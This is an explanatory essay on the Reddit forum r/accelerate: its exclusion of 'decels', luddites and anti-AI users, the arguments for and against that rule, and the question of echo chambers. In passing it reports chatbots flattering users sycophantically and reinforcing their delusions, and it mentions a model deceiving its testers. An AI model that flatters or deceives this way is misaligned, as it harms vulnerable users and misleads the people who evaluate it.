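# The rules by which r/accelerate excludes "decels", doomers and luddites, and the case for them

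## What is r/accelerate, and whom do its rules exclude?

r/accelerate is a forum on the website Reddit for people who want artificial intelligence (AI) to advance as fast as possible. Such people often call themselves accelerationists, a word that in this setting has nothing to do with its use on the far right. The forum is not open to everyone. Its moderators turn away people they regard as opposed to fast progress in AI, and the usual names for those people are "decels", "luddites" and "doomers". What someone has to say or believe to be turned away is hard to establish, because no press report or scholarly paper appears to quote the forum's rules. The nearest thing is a description in a commercial directory, which breaks off in the middle of a sentence and does not carry the forum's name.

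### How a subreddit is run

Reddit consists of many separate forums called subreddits. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as communities that users create, each with its own moderators and norms. Users submit posts, and others reply with comments. Volunteer moderators write the rules for their own subreddit and enforce them mainly by removing individual posts or comments, or by banning users from posting there. A banned user can still post elsewhere on Reddit.

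Moderators cannot read everything, so they also rely on user reports and on Automod, a program that usually looks for particular words, phrases or patterns. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes a new, optional Reddit tool that uses large language models (the technology behind chatbots) to judge whether a post goes against the "intent" of a rule. Moderators choose whether the tool flags suspect posts for review or removes them automatically. Reddit tried it in over 700 communities before planning a wider release. No public record shows whether r/accelerate uses it.

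Moderators have wide freedom in what they exclude, and many have used it either against AI or in its favour. In October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, a forum about software whose code anyone may reuse, barred AI projects, according to *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026). *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), a study of creative communities, describes subreddits that ban all AI-generated artwork. It also describes r/aiArt, a forum for such artwork, whose rules forbid users to question whether someone made an image with AI. Some of the moderators interviewed for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) objected to AI-generated content because they saw it as incompatible with their communities' values.

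Moderators of other communities also set rules based on their community's values. Most of those rules concern what people post, such as a picture, a software project or a question about a picture, whereas the description that probably belongs to r/accelerate names kinds of people.

### Where the labels come from

"Luddite" is the oldest of the labels. The first Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s, in a dispute over wages and working conditions, and the word later became an insult for anyone hostile to new technology. It is now common in quarrels about AI. When Zhang and colleagues considered using keywords to find Reddit posts about that conflict, "luddite" went on their list along with "AI slop" and "clanker", a rude name for an AI system. (Their study has no data on r/accelerate, which is not among the 74 subreddits they screened.)

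The other two labels became common in AI debates through effective accelerationism, usually written "e/acc". The earliest known reference to this movement is a newsletter that four pseudonymous authors published in May 2022. Its supporters hold that unrestricted technological progress, above all in AI, will solve problems such as poverty and climate change. They oppose AI regulation and generally consider the risk that AI will wipe out humanity negligible. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists take the risk of human extinction from AI very seriously. In 2023 e/acc became widely visible, and well-known investors, including Marc Andreessen, added the abbreviation to their social media profiles. Its supporters called their opponents "decels", short for "decelerationists", or "doomers".

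A decel wants technology to slow down, while a doomer, in this context, expects AI to end in catastrophe. Accelerationists have used "decel" for supporters of degrowth, who want less production and consumption for ecological and social reasons and need not have any particular view about AI. Someone who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone and that no government could stop it is a doomer but not much of a decel. An illustrator who wants image generators held back to protect the trade is a decel, but may have no opinion about the risk of extinction.

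In practice people use both words loosely. *Tech Strikes Back*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, recounts how AI leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement in May 2023 warning of the "risk of extinction from AI". They were building the technology as fast as anyone, so it is unclear whether "doomer" should cover them. The word has also been extended beyond fears of extinction. *the slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that e/acc is mostly dead and recalls that people in technology circles used to dismiss warnings about AI's economic effects as "doomerism", a usage that could cover even a student worried about finding a job.

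### The forum's founding and size

According to the Latin Times (2025), r/accelerate began as a "pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative" to more skeptical forums such as r/singularity and r/futurology. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses humans and change becomes extremely fast. r/singularity is a slightly surprising example of a skeptical forum, since the singularity is its whole subject. If this account is right, r/accelerate came out of a disagreement among people who already took the singularity seriously, over how welcome it was or how much doubt about it they wanted to read.

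The press coverage does not include the forum's founding date, but the forum was active by mid-2025, when reporters first noticed it.

Its size is also uncertain. The best figure comes from *Subreddits Similar To*, a page of forums resembling r/singularity published by Notifier, a company that offers keyword alerts for Reddit. A copy stored on 9 January 2026 includes a forum with 30,911 members whose description opens with a statement that "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs" "aren't welcome". The entry doesn't show the forum's name, so linking it to r/accelerate is an inference, though a fairly good one. The description calls the forum "Techno-Accelerationist", which fits the name, and the hostility to decels fits the Latin Times account of why the forum exists.

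The same page lists another unnamed forum, with 125 members, whose description begins "No decels or neutrals allowed" and presents it as a pro-singularity, pro-AI alternative to r/singularity, r/futurology and two others. That description is closer to the Latin Times' phrasing than anything in the larger entry. But 125 members in January 2026 is very few for a forum whose moderators had announced more than 100 bans the year before, so the small entry appears to belong to a separate forum with similar aims. Its refusal of "neutrals" should not be attributed to r/accelerate. The identification of the larer forum is still slightly uncertain, because more than one subreddit advertises itself in these terms.

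If the larger entry is r/accelerate, the forum it broke away from, r/singularity, had more than 120 times as many members, with 3,809,357 listed on the same Notifier page. *About r/singularity*, from The Hive Index, another directory of online communities, listed roughly 4.0 million by July 2026. About 240,000 of them had joined within the past year, nearly eight times the unnamed forum's entire membership. People whom r/accelerate turns away therefore have a far larger place to discuss the same subject.

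### What the wording covers

The visible part of r/accelerate's description, the short text that introduces the subreddit, consists of two complete sentences and the start of a third, which serve different purposes. Subreddits normally keep a separate list of rules, and r/accelerate's list may be more precise than its description.

The first sentence warns that "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs aren't welcome!" but doesn't mention removals or bans. It addresses types of people, and two of the three names are insults. Hardly anyone joins a forum thinking of themselves as a luddite, so somebody else has to apply the label. "Anti-AI" is the plainest of the three names but is still ambiguous. It clearly fits a person who wants AI abolished, but it is unclear whether it fits a programmer who uses AI every day and objects to companies training image generators on artists' work without permission.

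The word "doomer" does not appear in this list or the rest of the visible text, although accelerationists often use it alongside "decel". The missing part of the description or the full rules may exclude doomers by name. On the present evidence, the rules exclude a person who expects catastrophe only if the moderators count that person under one of the other labels.

The second sentence describes the forum as a "Techno-Accelerationist (Tech-Acc), Singularitarian & AI Maximalist Epistemic Community". A singularitarian believes that the singularity is coming and, usually, that people should help it along. "AI maximalist" has no settled definition, but presumably refers to someone who wants AI developed and used to the fullest extent. "Epistemic community" is a term from political science for a network of experts with shared beliefs and standards of evidence, which may suggest a reason for the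 exclusion. The sentence describes the group but does not set a condition of entry. A newcomer who is undecided about the singularity does not fit the description, but is not a luddite, a decel or an anti-AI either. The smaller forum refuses such neutrals, while the visible text of the larger forum's entry does not settle whether they are allowed.

The third sentence reads most like a rule, but it stops after "We exclude anyone advocating". Given what comes before, the missing words probably concern slowing or stopping AI, but that is a guess. To advocate something is to argue for it in public, so the sentence applies to what users say, not to their private opinions. A member who thinks AI development is moving too fast but only posts news about new models has not advocated anything.

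But the first sentence supports the opposite reading. Someone can be a decel without saying so, and if decels as such are unwelcome, a silent one is only tolerated. In practice the two readings will often give the same result, because moderators learn what users believe mainly from what they write. The results can differ when a user has expressed opinions elsewhere. Suppose someone has argued for a pause in AI research on another subreddit, and then asks a technical question on r/accelerate. The question would be harmless under a rule against advocacy on the forum, but under a rule against decels the moderators could ban the person for being one. The word "anyone" fits either reading, since the rule doesn't specify where the advocacy has to take place.

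The visible text of the rules leaves unclear how much counts as advocacy. Calling for a worldwide moratorium on AI surely does. Saying that a company should have tested a product for another month before releasing it is also, strictly speaking, a call for something to happen more slowly, yet many people who are keen on AI would say it. Moderators have to decide such cases, and they may well decide them differently from one week to the next. Automod could be of only limited help, because it can find the word "pause" but can't distinguish a user who calls for a pause from one who quotes such a call in order to attack it. A tool that judges posts by the intent of a rule might do better with that example, although moderators would still have to decide what the intent was.

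### The bans of 2025

No press report or study has counted r/accelerate's removals or bans of decels. Press coverage of the subreddit's enforcement has instead concerned users who were, if anything, too enthusiastic about AI.

In mid-2025 the moderators announced that they had been quietly banning "a bunch of schizoposters", as reported in 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*. These users believed, after long exchanges with chatbots, that they had made an incredible discovery, or had created a god or become one. The moderators said they had banned over 100 users and had seen an "uptick" that month. According to the Latin Times, some of the users claimed to have unlocked "spiritual truths" or built "recursive AI". Both the number and the diagnosis come from the moderators, who were judging strangers by their posts, and "schizoposter" is internet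 slang, not a clinical term.

The moderators put part of the blame on the technology. One of them called large language models "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for heavy flattery) that reinforce "unstable and narcissistic personalities". On this account, a chatbot agrees with a user's grand idea and praises it, the user comes back with a grander one, and the praise continues. Although their forum is devoted to speeding AI up, the moderators were willing to criticize existing AI products in public. Their criticism had some basis, since OpenAI had recently admitted that GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

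The forum called these people "Neural Howlround" posters. Howlround is the shriek a loudspeaker makes when a microphone picks up its sound and feeds it back in. The forum took the phrase from a self-published paper about recursive feedback loops in AI. No independent experts had reviewed the paper, so it is weak support for a label that moderators attach to people they ban, particularly in a forum that calls itself an epistemic community (if the directory entry is its own).

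Better evidence on the flattery came the following year from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, often telling users that they were unique and that their ideas had grand implications. More than 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots together, showed signs of delusion. This fits the moderators' view that flattery and delusion go together, but the sample was small and included only people who reported harm, so the study cannot show how common such cases are or whether "narcissistic personalities" are especially prone to them.

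## Why exclude opponents, and how strong are the reasons?

No press report or paper appears to record the moderators of r/accelerate explaining why they exclude decels. The press has reported one reason for the forum's existence. The rest of the case here consists of arguments that a defender of the rule could offer.

### A place of their own

The only reported reason is that r/singularity and r/futurology were too skeptical, and that wording is a Latin Times reporter's, not a moderator's. A defender might argue that as the large forums grew, people who disliked AI moved in, until a thread about a new model was likely to turn into an argument about whether anyone should have built it. On this view, supporters could start again elsewhere, but without a barrier the same thing would happen. If one in a hundred members of r/singularity joined r/accelerate, they would outnumber its roughly 31,000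 members.

Nobody seems to have measured opinion on r/singularity over time, so it is hard to say how far the forum had really changed. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) provides the closest long-run evidence. It traced attitudes to generative AI in Reddit discussions from November 2022 to June 2025 and found that trust moderately outweighed distrust throughout. The subreddits studied included both r/singularity and r/futurology, so this is some evidence against a takeover by opponents. But the result combines many forums, and people who trust AI products may still want governments to slow AI companies down.

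Zhang and colleagues also measured how often posts were rude or insulting. In a group of four general AI forums that included r/singularity, 4.4% of posts were toxic, and about two-thirds of the toxic posts attacked AI systems and companies. These figures make it less likely that abuse drove accelerationists out, but they don't rule it out, because r/singularity supplied only about a ninth of the group's posts and the researchers did not examine comments, where much of the arguing happens. The figures also don't show whether polite doubt drove accelerationists out, since a courteous post calling for a halt to AI research would not count as toxic.

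Some large technical forums have restricted talk of AI. Tom's Hardware's *The largest programming community on Reddit just banned all content* describes a two-to-four-week trial ban on posts about large language models in r/programming. r/opensource banned AI projects when r/accelerate had already been running for more than a year, so that ban can't have been a motive for founding r/accelerate. Such bans give AI enthusiasts a reason to want somewhere to talk, but not a reason to exclude decels from it.

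The displacement argument supports some kind of barrier around a small forum. But the harm it describes depends on how many opponents join, and the rule excludes even the first. One polite skeptic among 31,000 enthusiasts displaces nobody, so moderators could wait until opponents were taking over threads and then limit how often they posted.

The rule is also in some tension with what accelerationists have said about their own movement. According to The New Atlantis, the founders of e/acc believed that a fearful "monoculture" had captured the technology world, and they wanted more ideas and competition. A forum for accelerationists adds a competitor, but inside the forum the rule produces the uniformity that the founders complained about.

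### Not having to start from the beginning

A second argument, reconstructed here, is that people who already want AI to advance quickly can discuss what is holding it back, such as chips, electricity or regulation, but they can't get far if half the replies dispute the goal. Specialists also work from shared assumptions. Biologists at a conference on evolution, for example, aren't expected to answer creationists before discussing their research.

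But the biologists' premise has survived many attempts to refute it. "AI should advance as fast as possible" combines a value judgment with a disputed prediction about the consequences. A group can reasonably take such a premise for granted while it makes plans, but the group's agreement is then no evidence that the premise is true.

A strict rule could also block questions that accelerationists have their own reasons to ask. For example, a member might want a company to delay a product because a serious accident would bring years of harsh regulation and slow AI down much more than the delay would.

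Two other forums have dealt with the same problem differently. The Motte, a site for discussing contentious political and cultural subjects, began on Reddit and moved to its own servers. Its *Rules* describe the site's purpose as discussion among people who "may hold dramatically different beliefs", and they include an instruction not to "build consensus or enforce ideological conformity". That instruction is mostly about how people write, and it is aimed at phrases such as "As everyone knows". The reason given, that starting from an assumption of agreement tends to quash disagreement, is close to the opposite of the shared-premises argument.

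The Motte also has ways to keep one dispute from taking over the forum. Its moderators keep the most heated political subjects in a single thread, discourage people from posting about only one topic, and ask for more evidence when a claim is more inflammatory. r/accelerate could similarly have a regular thread for objections to acceleration and remove them everywhere else, so that members could discuss chips without being drawn into that debate. The Motte's approach takes work, since its moderators have to judge tone and effort case by case, and they reject more than 90% of user reports. The comparison is also limited because The Motte, unlike r/accelerate, exists for disagreement.

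LessWrong is a closer match, since its moderators openly exclude people. One of them has called the site a walled garden that nobody has a default right to enter, and has defended limiting some users to, for example, one comment every three days. A user under such a limit can still object to it and discuss their own posts. In this moderator's experience, rate limits cause less escalation than bans and are easier to reverse.

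The larger difference from r/accelerate is in the grounds for exclusion. The LessWrong moderator was comfortable turning people away for how they reason, for instance if they argue from authority or won't think in probabilities, but not for their conclusions. The moderator also claimed to set a higher bar for limiting people who disagreed with them than for people who agreed. This is a self-assessment, and at least one user under a limit thought the decisions were arbitrary. Moderators who judge reasoning can also end up excluding people for their opinions if they find bad reasoning mainly in views they dislike. Still, a decel who argues carefully could meet LessWrong's standard, while the description that is probably r/accelerate's makes decels unwelcome however well they argue.

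The shared-premises argument supports a rule about topics much better than a rule about people. A topic rule would let a decel who knows about power grids answer a question about them.

### Exit and retaliation

Another reconstructed argument is that exclusion does very little harm to the excluded, since they can still read r/accelerate and can post in the much larger r/singularity. Users who don't like any existing forum can start their own. PC Format's *Moderatorzy Reddita zakazują projektów open source z AI* (2026) describes how users protested after the ban in r/opensource and started a rival subreddit.

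Leaving is not always so easy, because a new forum starts with no readers. Zorz notes that r/opensource's new rules also shut out developers who maintain a project alone and people who don't speak English. These people may need an established audience to get their work noticed. Decels are in a better position, so this argument is a fairly strong defense against the charge of unfairness. It doesn't address the loss to members who stay and no longer hear from the people who left.

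A defender might add that anti-AI communities also exclude their opponents, and at least one has. Zhang and colleagues found that in 2023 the moderators of an anti-AI subreddit announced that they were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that usually did this were down. In 2026 someone posting in a pro-AI subreddit asked why that community did not use a bot to ban members of anti-AI subreddits. Two examples from outside r/accelerate can't show how common the practice is or that it influenced r/accelerate's moderators.

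Bans based on membership are also imprecise. *Community fission*, a work on communities that have split away from Reddit, describes a woman who was removed from Female Dating Strategy, a dating-advice community, after she joined a discussion of male sexual assault in an unrelated subreddit. A bot that bans everyone who posts in an anti-AI forum would also ban people who went there to argue for AI.

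Reciprocity may explain why accelerationists feel entitled to a rule like this one, but it does much less to justify it. Retaliation makes sense as a policy when it falls on the people who started the trouble and stops when they stop. The visible wording of r/accelerate's rule includes neither condition. An illustrator who opposes AI but has never moderated a forum is as unwelcome as the moderators who ran the bots, and would remain so even if every anti-AI forum began admitting AI supporters.

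A stronger argument for exclusion is that it protects the forum. If opponents were organizing to flood it with reports and hostile votes, moderators would have good reason to ban those involved. But they would be banning people for what they did, so the same reason would apply equally to accelerationists who did it.

### The claim to be an epistemic community

The phrase "epistemic community" in the probable description suggests a more ambitious defense, that the forum is a group with common standards of knowledge and excludes people who don't share them. The moderators are not known to have made this argument, and they may just have liked the sound of the phrase. But the phrase has a fairly exact meaning in political science, so we can check how well it fits the forum.

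Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy there. Its members share four further things:

- values, which give them a reason to act
- beliefs about cause and effect, drawn from their analysis of problems in the field
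- tests of validity, meaning agreed criteria for weighing and checking claims
- a policy aim, meaning a common set of practices directed at those problems, presumably in the belief that this will improve human welfare.

Haas was trying to explain how governments decide what they want on technical questions that officials don't understand well, such as how to protect the ozone layer. Officials turn to specialists, and a network of specialists who agree can shape the policy of several countries at once.

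r/accelerate does not appear to meet the main condition, which is recognized expertise. Some members may well be AI researchers. But there is no sign that the forum asks for qualifications, and no record of a government or anyone else turning to it for advice. A looser reading of the term doesn't help much. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that researchers had applied the idea too narrowly, mostly to groups of scientists, but still described epistemic communities as professional networks with authoritative expertise.

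The forum does better on shared values, since it exists for people who are enthusiastic about AI. Its members probably also share causal beliefs, such as that faster progress in AI will cure diseases and reduce poverty. Haas required such beliefs to come from the members' own analysis, and it is unknown whether they do here. Members have a common policy aim in the ordinary sense that they want AI to speed up, but a political campaign has an aim in that sense too.

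There is some evidence that r/accelerate's moderators test the validity of claims. 404 Media reported that they banned delusional users who were making claims that flattered AI. A forum that wanted only good news about AI might have welcomed those users, so the moderators do have some standard besides enthusiasm. But it is a low standard, and they described it as a judgment about unstable people, not as a method for checking claims.

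Haas also argued that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. By that test, a forum that requires its members to support acceleration resembles an interest group, because its rule would exclude members who changed their minds because of the evidence and said so.

Philosophers often use "epistemic community" more loosely, for any group of people who learn from one another. r/accelerate easily fits that definition, but so does r/singularity, and fitting it is not a reason to exclude anyone.

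### Several groups instead of one

The looser meaning leads to what may be the best theoretical argument for a separate forum. The argument comes from the philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). Zollman was writing about scientists, not Reddit, and the moderators are not known to have used his argument.

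In rough outline, Zollman's 2007 model, which builds on earlier work in economics, has a group of doctors choose between an old treatment and a new one. They know how often the old one works, but not whether the new one is somewhat better or somewhat worse. In each round, every doctor uses whichever treatment looks better to them, then sees their own results and those of certain other doctors, called neighbors. Everyone updates their beliefs before the next round by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

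A small example (with larger differences than Zollman used) shows what can go wrong. Say the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one works either 60% or 40% of the time. A doctor who is 60% confident in the new treatment tries it on ten patients. Even if it really is the better one, there is about a one in six chance that four or fewer will recover. If exactly four recover, the odds that the new treatment is better fall by a factor of

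(0.6⁴ × 0.4⁶) / (0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶) = (0.4/0.6)² = 4/9.

The doctor's odds go from 3:2 to 2:3, so the doctor's confidence drops from 60% to 40%. The doctor then returns to the old treatment and stops producing evidence about the new one.

If every doctor sees every other doctor's results, good results elsewhere will usually outweigh one unlucky run. Occasionally, though, the combined results are unlucky too, and all the doctors may give up on the new treatment at about the same time. Nobody is then still trying it, so nobody finds out that they were wrong. If the doctors are instead arranged in a ring, and each sees only the results of the two on either side, an unlucky run discourages a few of them while others carry on, and later successes can win the discouraged ones back. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups settled on the better option more often than fully connected groups, but took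 longer to settle.

Zollman's 2010 paper uses stomach ulcers as a real example. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, researchers largely dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The idea was right, but it did not regain support until the 1980s.

Applied to Reddit, the argument would be that if everyone who cares about AI talked in one forum, a run of bad news could turn them all against a promising idea at once. Enthusiasts in a separate forum would keep the idea alive long enough to find out whether it was any good. Forums of pessimists would do the same for pessimistic ideas.

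Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), running the model with a wider range of settings. They found that sparse connections helped only on especially hard problems, where the two options were nearly equal, each round brought little evidence, and the group was small. On easier problems, sparse and fully connected groups both almost always found the better option, and the fully connected groups found it faster. A defender of r/accelerate could reasonably say that the future of AI is a very hard problem with little evidence, but the forum has tens of thousands of members, while the groups in Zollman's 2007 simulations had around ten or fewer.

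Even where the effect holds, it applies to the whole population of inquirers. Zollman's ring does better because its members, as a group, keep trying both options for longer. The doctors in any one part of the ring may still reason badly, and some persist only because they haven't seen results from elsewhere in the ring. Similarly, r/accelerate might be useful to the wider debate about AI even if its own members were badly informed.

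The ring also connects people differently than the forum does. Zollman's doctors don't choose neighbors who agree with them, and results that change one doctor's mind can eventually affect the whole ring. r/accelerate sorts people by opinion and then lets them all talk to each other, so within the forum they are closer to the fully connected group that can give up on a good idea too early. Members can still read other forums, which helps, and the benefit to everyone else depends on outsiders reading r/accelerate.

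Zollman's 2010 paper also describes a way to get the benefit without excluding anyone. A fully connected group could keep considering both options if its members began with strong opinions and were hard to persuade. Groups with both strong opinions and sparse connections did worse, because members held on to their first views for too long. Committed accelerationists presumably have strong opinions already. If so, the model gives them a reason to stay in r/singularity and argue.

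## Do the rules create an echo chamber, and what talk of AI risk do they leave?

The obvious objection to excluding opponents from a forum is that it creates an echo chamber, where members hear only agreement and become overconfident. Nobody appears to have published this or any other criticism of r/accelerate's rule. The 2025 press reports on the forum were mainly about users with delusions, although 404 Media also quoted a moderator who said the forum was meant to be r/singularity without the decels. Critics have instead written about the effective accelerationist movement. Some of their complaints bear on the rule, but r/accelerate's moderators didn't write the movement's manifestos and may not agree with them.

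### Criticism of the wider movement

The complaint closest to the rule is about the word "decel". Mike Brock, a former technology executive, argued in Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) that the label makes doubts about acceleration look "morally suspect" as well as wrong, so caution looks like weakness. He called this "epistemic authoritarianism" and compared the movement to fascism.

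The comparison with fascism is overblown, because Brock's evidence is mostly a manifesto by one investor, Marc Andreessen. The narrower complaint about the label "decel" is stronger, and it fits a subreddit better than the movement. People called decels on social media can usually reply, but a moderator on r/accelerate can ban anyone they decide is a decel. Still, anyone can leave the forum, so "authoritarian" is a strong word for it.

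In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, a 2023 essay in The Economist, Henry Farrell, a professor of international affairs, compared accelerationists and people who fear an AI catastrophe to warring sects whose quarrel had pushed practical questions aside. The main event at that year's British summit on AI policy was about threats to human survival and AI's great promise, while a small meeting elsewhere discussed communities, transparency and power. If Farrell is right, r/accelerate might learn less from doomers than from people who have no view on the singularity but want to know who will control AI. A hurried moderator could easily mistake those people for anti-AIs.

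### Bubble or echo chamber?

"Echo chamber" has no agreed meaning. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) notes that researchers have defined it and the related term "epistemic bubble" in so many ways that their findings sometimes can't be compared. The most influential attempt to distinguish the two is the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018).

Nguyen defines an epistemic bubble as a network that leaves out relevant voices, so its members miss facts and arguments they need. A bubble can form without anyone intending it. Someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics might get excellent news about avant-garde art and fail to notice that the country was sliding into fascism. This could happen even if every professor were reliable, because the problem is who is missing from the network.

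Members of an echo chamber trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, because the group discredits outsiders and builds up the credibility of its own members. Anyone who wants to belong has to accept certain core beliefs, including reasons to distrust outsiders.

An outside argument may change the minds of people in a bubble, because they have no particular reason to dismiss it. People in an echo chamber have already learned an explanation for why outsiders make such arguments, so hearing one may only strengthen their distrust.

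A ban by itself produces a bubble, because it removes a voice without telling the remaining members that the voice was unreliable. Nguyen describes bubbles as forming by omission, and the omission can be deliberate, since Nguyen counts censorship among the causes. So if r/accelerate's moderators enforce the rule, the forum is a bubble on at least one subject, the case for slowing AI down.

Members can read other forums, which is a good reply to the charge that r/accelerate is a bubble. Nguyen thinks much of the trouble comes from building a network for one purpose and using it for another, as when people choose friends for their company and then rely on them for news. Someone who visits r/accelerate to share their excitement and follows the debate about AI elsewhere loses very little, but someone who gets most of their AI news there loses more. It is unknown how many members belong to each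 group.

The same reply is weak against the charge that r/accelerate is an echo chamber. Nguyen points out that an echo chamber can exist even where information flows freely, because it affects which information people believe. A member could read r/singularity every day and discount all of it.

Other subreddits have exclusion rules too, but a ban on AI projects, like the one Zorz described in r/opensource, does much less than r/accelerate's rules to limit the arguments members hear.

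The best evidence that r/accelerate is an echo chamber is its vocabulary. "Luddite" suggests that someone opposes technology out of fear or ignorance, which is a reason to ignore what they say about it. "Anti-AI" just states a position, and "decel" does much the same, but more rudely. "Decel" is also the kind of private jargon that Rush Limbaugh used to sharpen the line between his followers and everyone else, according to a study of American conservative talk radio by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, which Nguyen draws on.

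But Limbaugh also explained opposing views to his listeners in ways that discredited anyone who held them, and the visible part of r/accelerate's description contains nothing like that. Andreessen's manifesto comes closer. As Farrell reports, it equates efforts to slow AI with murder, and a reader who accepted that would have little reason to listen patiently to a decel. It is unknown whether r/accelerate's members accept it.

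The 2025 bans are some evidence that r/accelerate is not an echo chamber. Members of an echo chamber trust each other a great deal, but the bans suggest that the moderators don't trust everyone who is enthusiastic about AI.

The echo chamber charge is therefore unproven. A study could test it by comparing how members respond to the same safety finding when it comes from an AI company and when it comes from a group campaigning for a pause. The charge would look weak if members discussed the evidence in both cases, and strong if they discussed the company's evidence but the campaigners' motives. No such study appears to exist.

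### Insults in similar forums

The closest available measure of distrust is rudeness. It is only a rough sign, but a group that constantly insults its opponents probably doesn't take their arguments very seriously.

Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts written between November 2022 and June 2026 in 25 subreddits. They kept about 336,000 after removing, among others, posts with little or no text. Three researchers read a sample of 766 posts and marked a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make a reader likely to leave the discussion. The team then tested several language models against these judgments and used the best one, GPT-5.4-mini, to label the rest.

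| Type of forum | Forums | Posts analyzed | Toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 4 | 14,433 | 35.6% |
| Anti-AI | 15 | 41,447 | 29.1% |
| Mixed | 2 | 8,896 | 24.7% |
| General, including r/singularity | 4 | 270,869 | 4.4% |

The differences among the first three types were not statistically significant when each forum counted as one observation, so the study does not show that AI's supporters are ruder than its opponents. The gap between all three and the general forums is much too large for the language model's mistakes to explain. In the human-labeled sample, the model missed 24 of 112 toxic posts and wrongly flagged 32 of the other 654.

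In the pro-AI forums, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked AI's opponents, or roughly 24% of all the posts analyzed there. In the anti-AI forums, 46.5% of toxic posts attacked AI's supporters, or about 14% of all posts. Some of the insults were about competence, such as a pro-AI post that called its targets "clueless fools" who didn't know how much manual control goes into AI images. This is close to what Nguyen means by discrediting, because it portrays the targets as ignorant of the subject.

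The sample does not include r/accelerate, so the pro-AI figure should not be read as an estimate for it. r/DefendingAIArt supplied 13,613 of the 14,433 pro-AI posts and had a rate of 37.2%, compared with 9.8% for the other three pro-AI forums combined. The pro-AI figure therefore mostly describes one forum devoted to a bitter dispute over art, and r/accelerate could just as easily resemble the other three.

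The researchers also left out comments, as well as posts that moderators had removed or users had deleted. A strictly moderated forum would therefore look more polite in this data than its users were.

The mixed forums, where supporters and opponents argue with each other, were no more toxic than the one-sided forums. This is evidence against one possible defense of exclusion, that keeping the two sides apart reduces toxicity. But the evidence is thin, because nearly all the mixed posts came from one subreddit, r/aiwars, and it doesn't show what would happen if r/accelerate let decels in.

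### What agreement in the forum is worth

Banning opponents makes the remaining members look more united even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, of whom 300 favor slowing AI down, and the moderators ban 90% of those 300. That removes 270 people and leaves 730, of whom 30 still favor slowing down:

30 / 730 ≈ 4.1%.

Support for slowing down has fallen from 30% to about 4%. A newcomer might conclude that almost everyone who follows AI closely wants it to go faster, when all that has happened is that 270 people have gone. (The numbers are invented, since nobody has published the share of decels that r/accelerate bans.)

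The bans also hide later changes of opinion. If worrying news had raised support for slowing down to 500 of the original 1,000 members, and the moderators had again banned 90% of those supporters, 50 of the remaining 550 members, or 9.1%, would favor it. Support would be 20 percentage points higher than in the first case among the original members, but only five points higher among those who remained. The number of bans, 450 instead of 270, would be a better sign of the change, if the moderators published it. Visible dissent would probably be even lower than these percentages, because the remaining opponents would have good reason to keep quiet.

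Nguyen makes the same point with the example of someone who believes in the Paleo diet and picks advisers because they believe in it too. The advisers' agreement gives that person little further evidence for the diet, even if each adviser reached the belief independently, because choosing them for that belief guaranteed that they would agree. Nguyen would also discount their agreement on anything that follows from the belief.

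In practice the problem probably spreads further, because opinions about AI come in clusters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was that people can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly. Experts who wanted people to soon build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) gave this statement an average of 3.4, while those who thought nobody should ever build it gave the statement an average of 1.8.

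Whether an off switch would work is a factual question that doesn't depend on how fast anyone wants AI to develop. But if a forum keeps people who want AI soon and bans people who want it stopped, its members will probably be more confident in the off switch than a mixed group would be. They may never notice that the rule contributed to this, since nobody was banned for their opinion about off switches.

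Agreement on r/accelerate can still be informative on questions that have little to do with the rule, such as which of two models writes better code. A good argument is no worse for appearing there, although the people most likely to find its flaws may be missing. Members' criticism of AI deserves extra weight. For example, the moderators' 2025 warning about chatbots that flatter unstable people is harder to attribute to prejudice than the same warning from an anti-AI forum.

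### Which talk of AI risk the wording allows

The rule need not end discussion of AI's dangers. There is no public record of how the moderators have treated posts about AI risk, so this interpretation relies on the visible text of the description that is probably r/accelerate's. Its first sentence makes luddites, decels and anti-AIs unwelcome, and a later one begins "We exclude anyone advocating" before the text breaks off.

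The rule almost certainly excludes calls for a pause in AI development. Its wording makes no exception for people who like AI and want a pause only until a particular problem is solved.

News of a safety finding seems to be allowed. A member who posts a report that a new model deceived its testers isn't advocating anything, and people who want AI to advance quickly have good reason to want to know about it. The moderators' own warning about chatbots suggests that harm from AI can be discussed, although moderators don't need permission to post, so their example may not apply to members. A member who posted only bad news might still get into trouble if the moderators took the pattern as a sign that the member was a decel.

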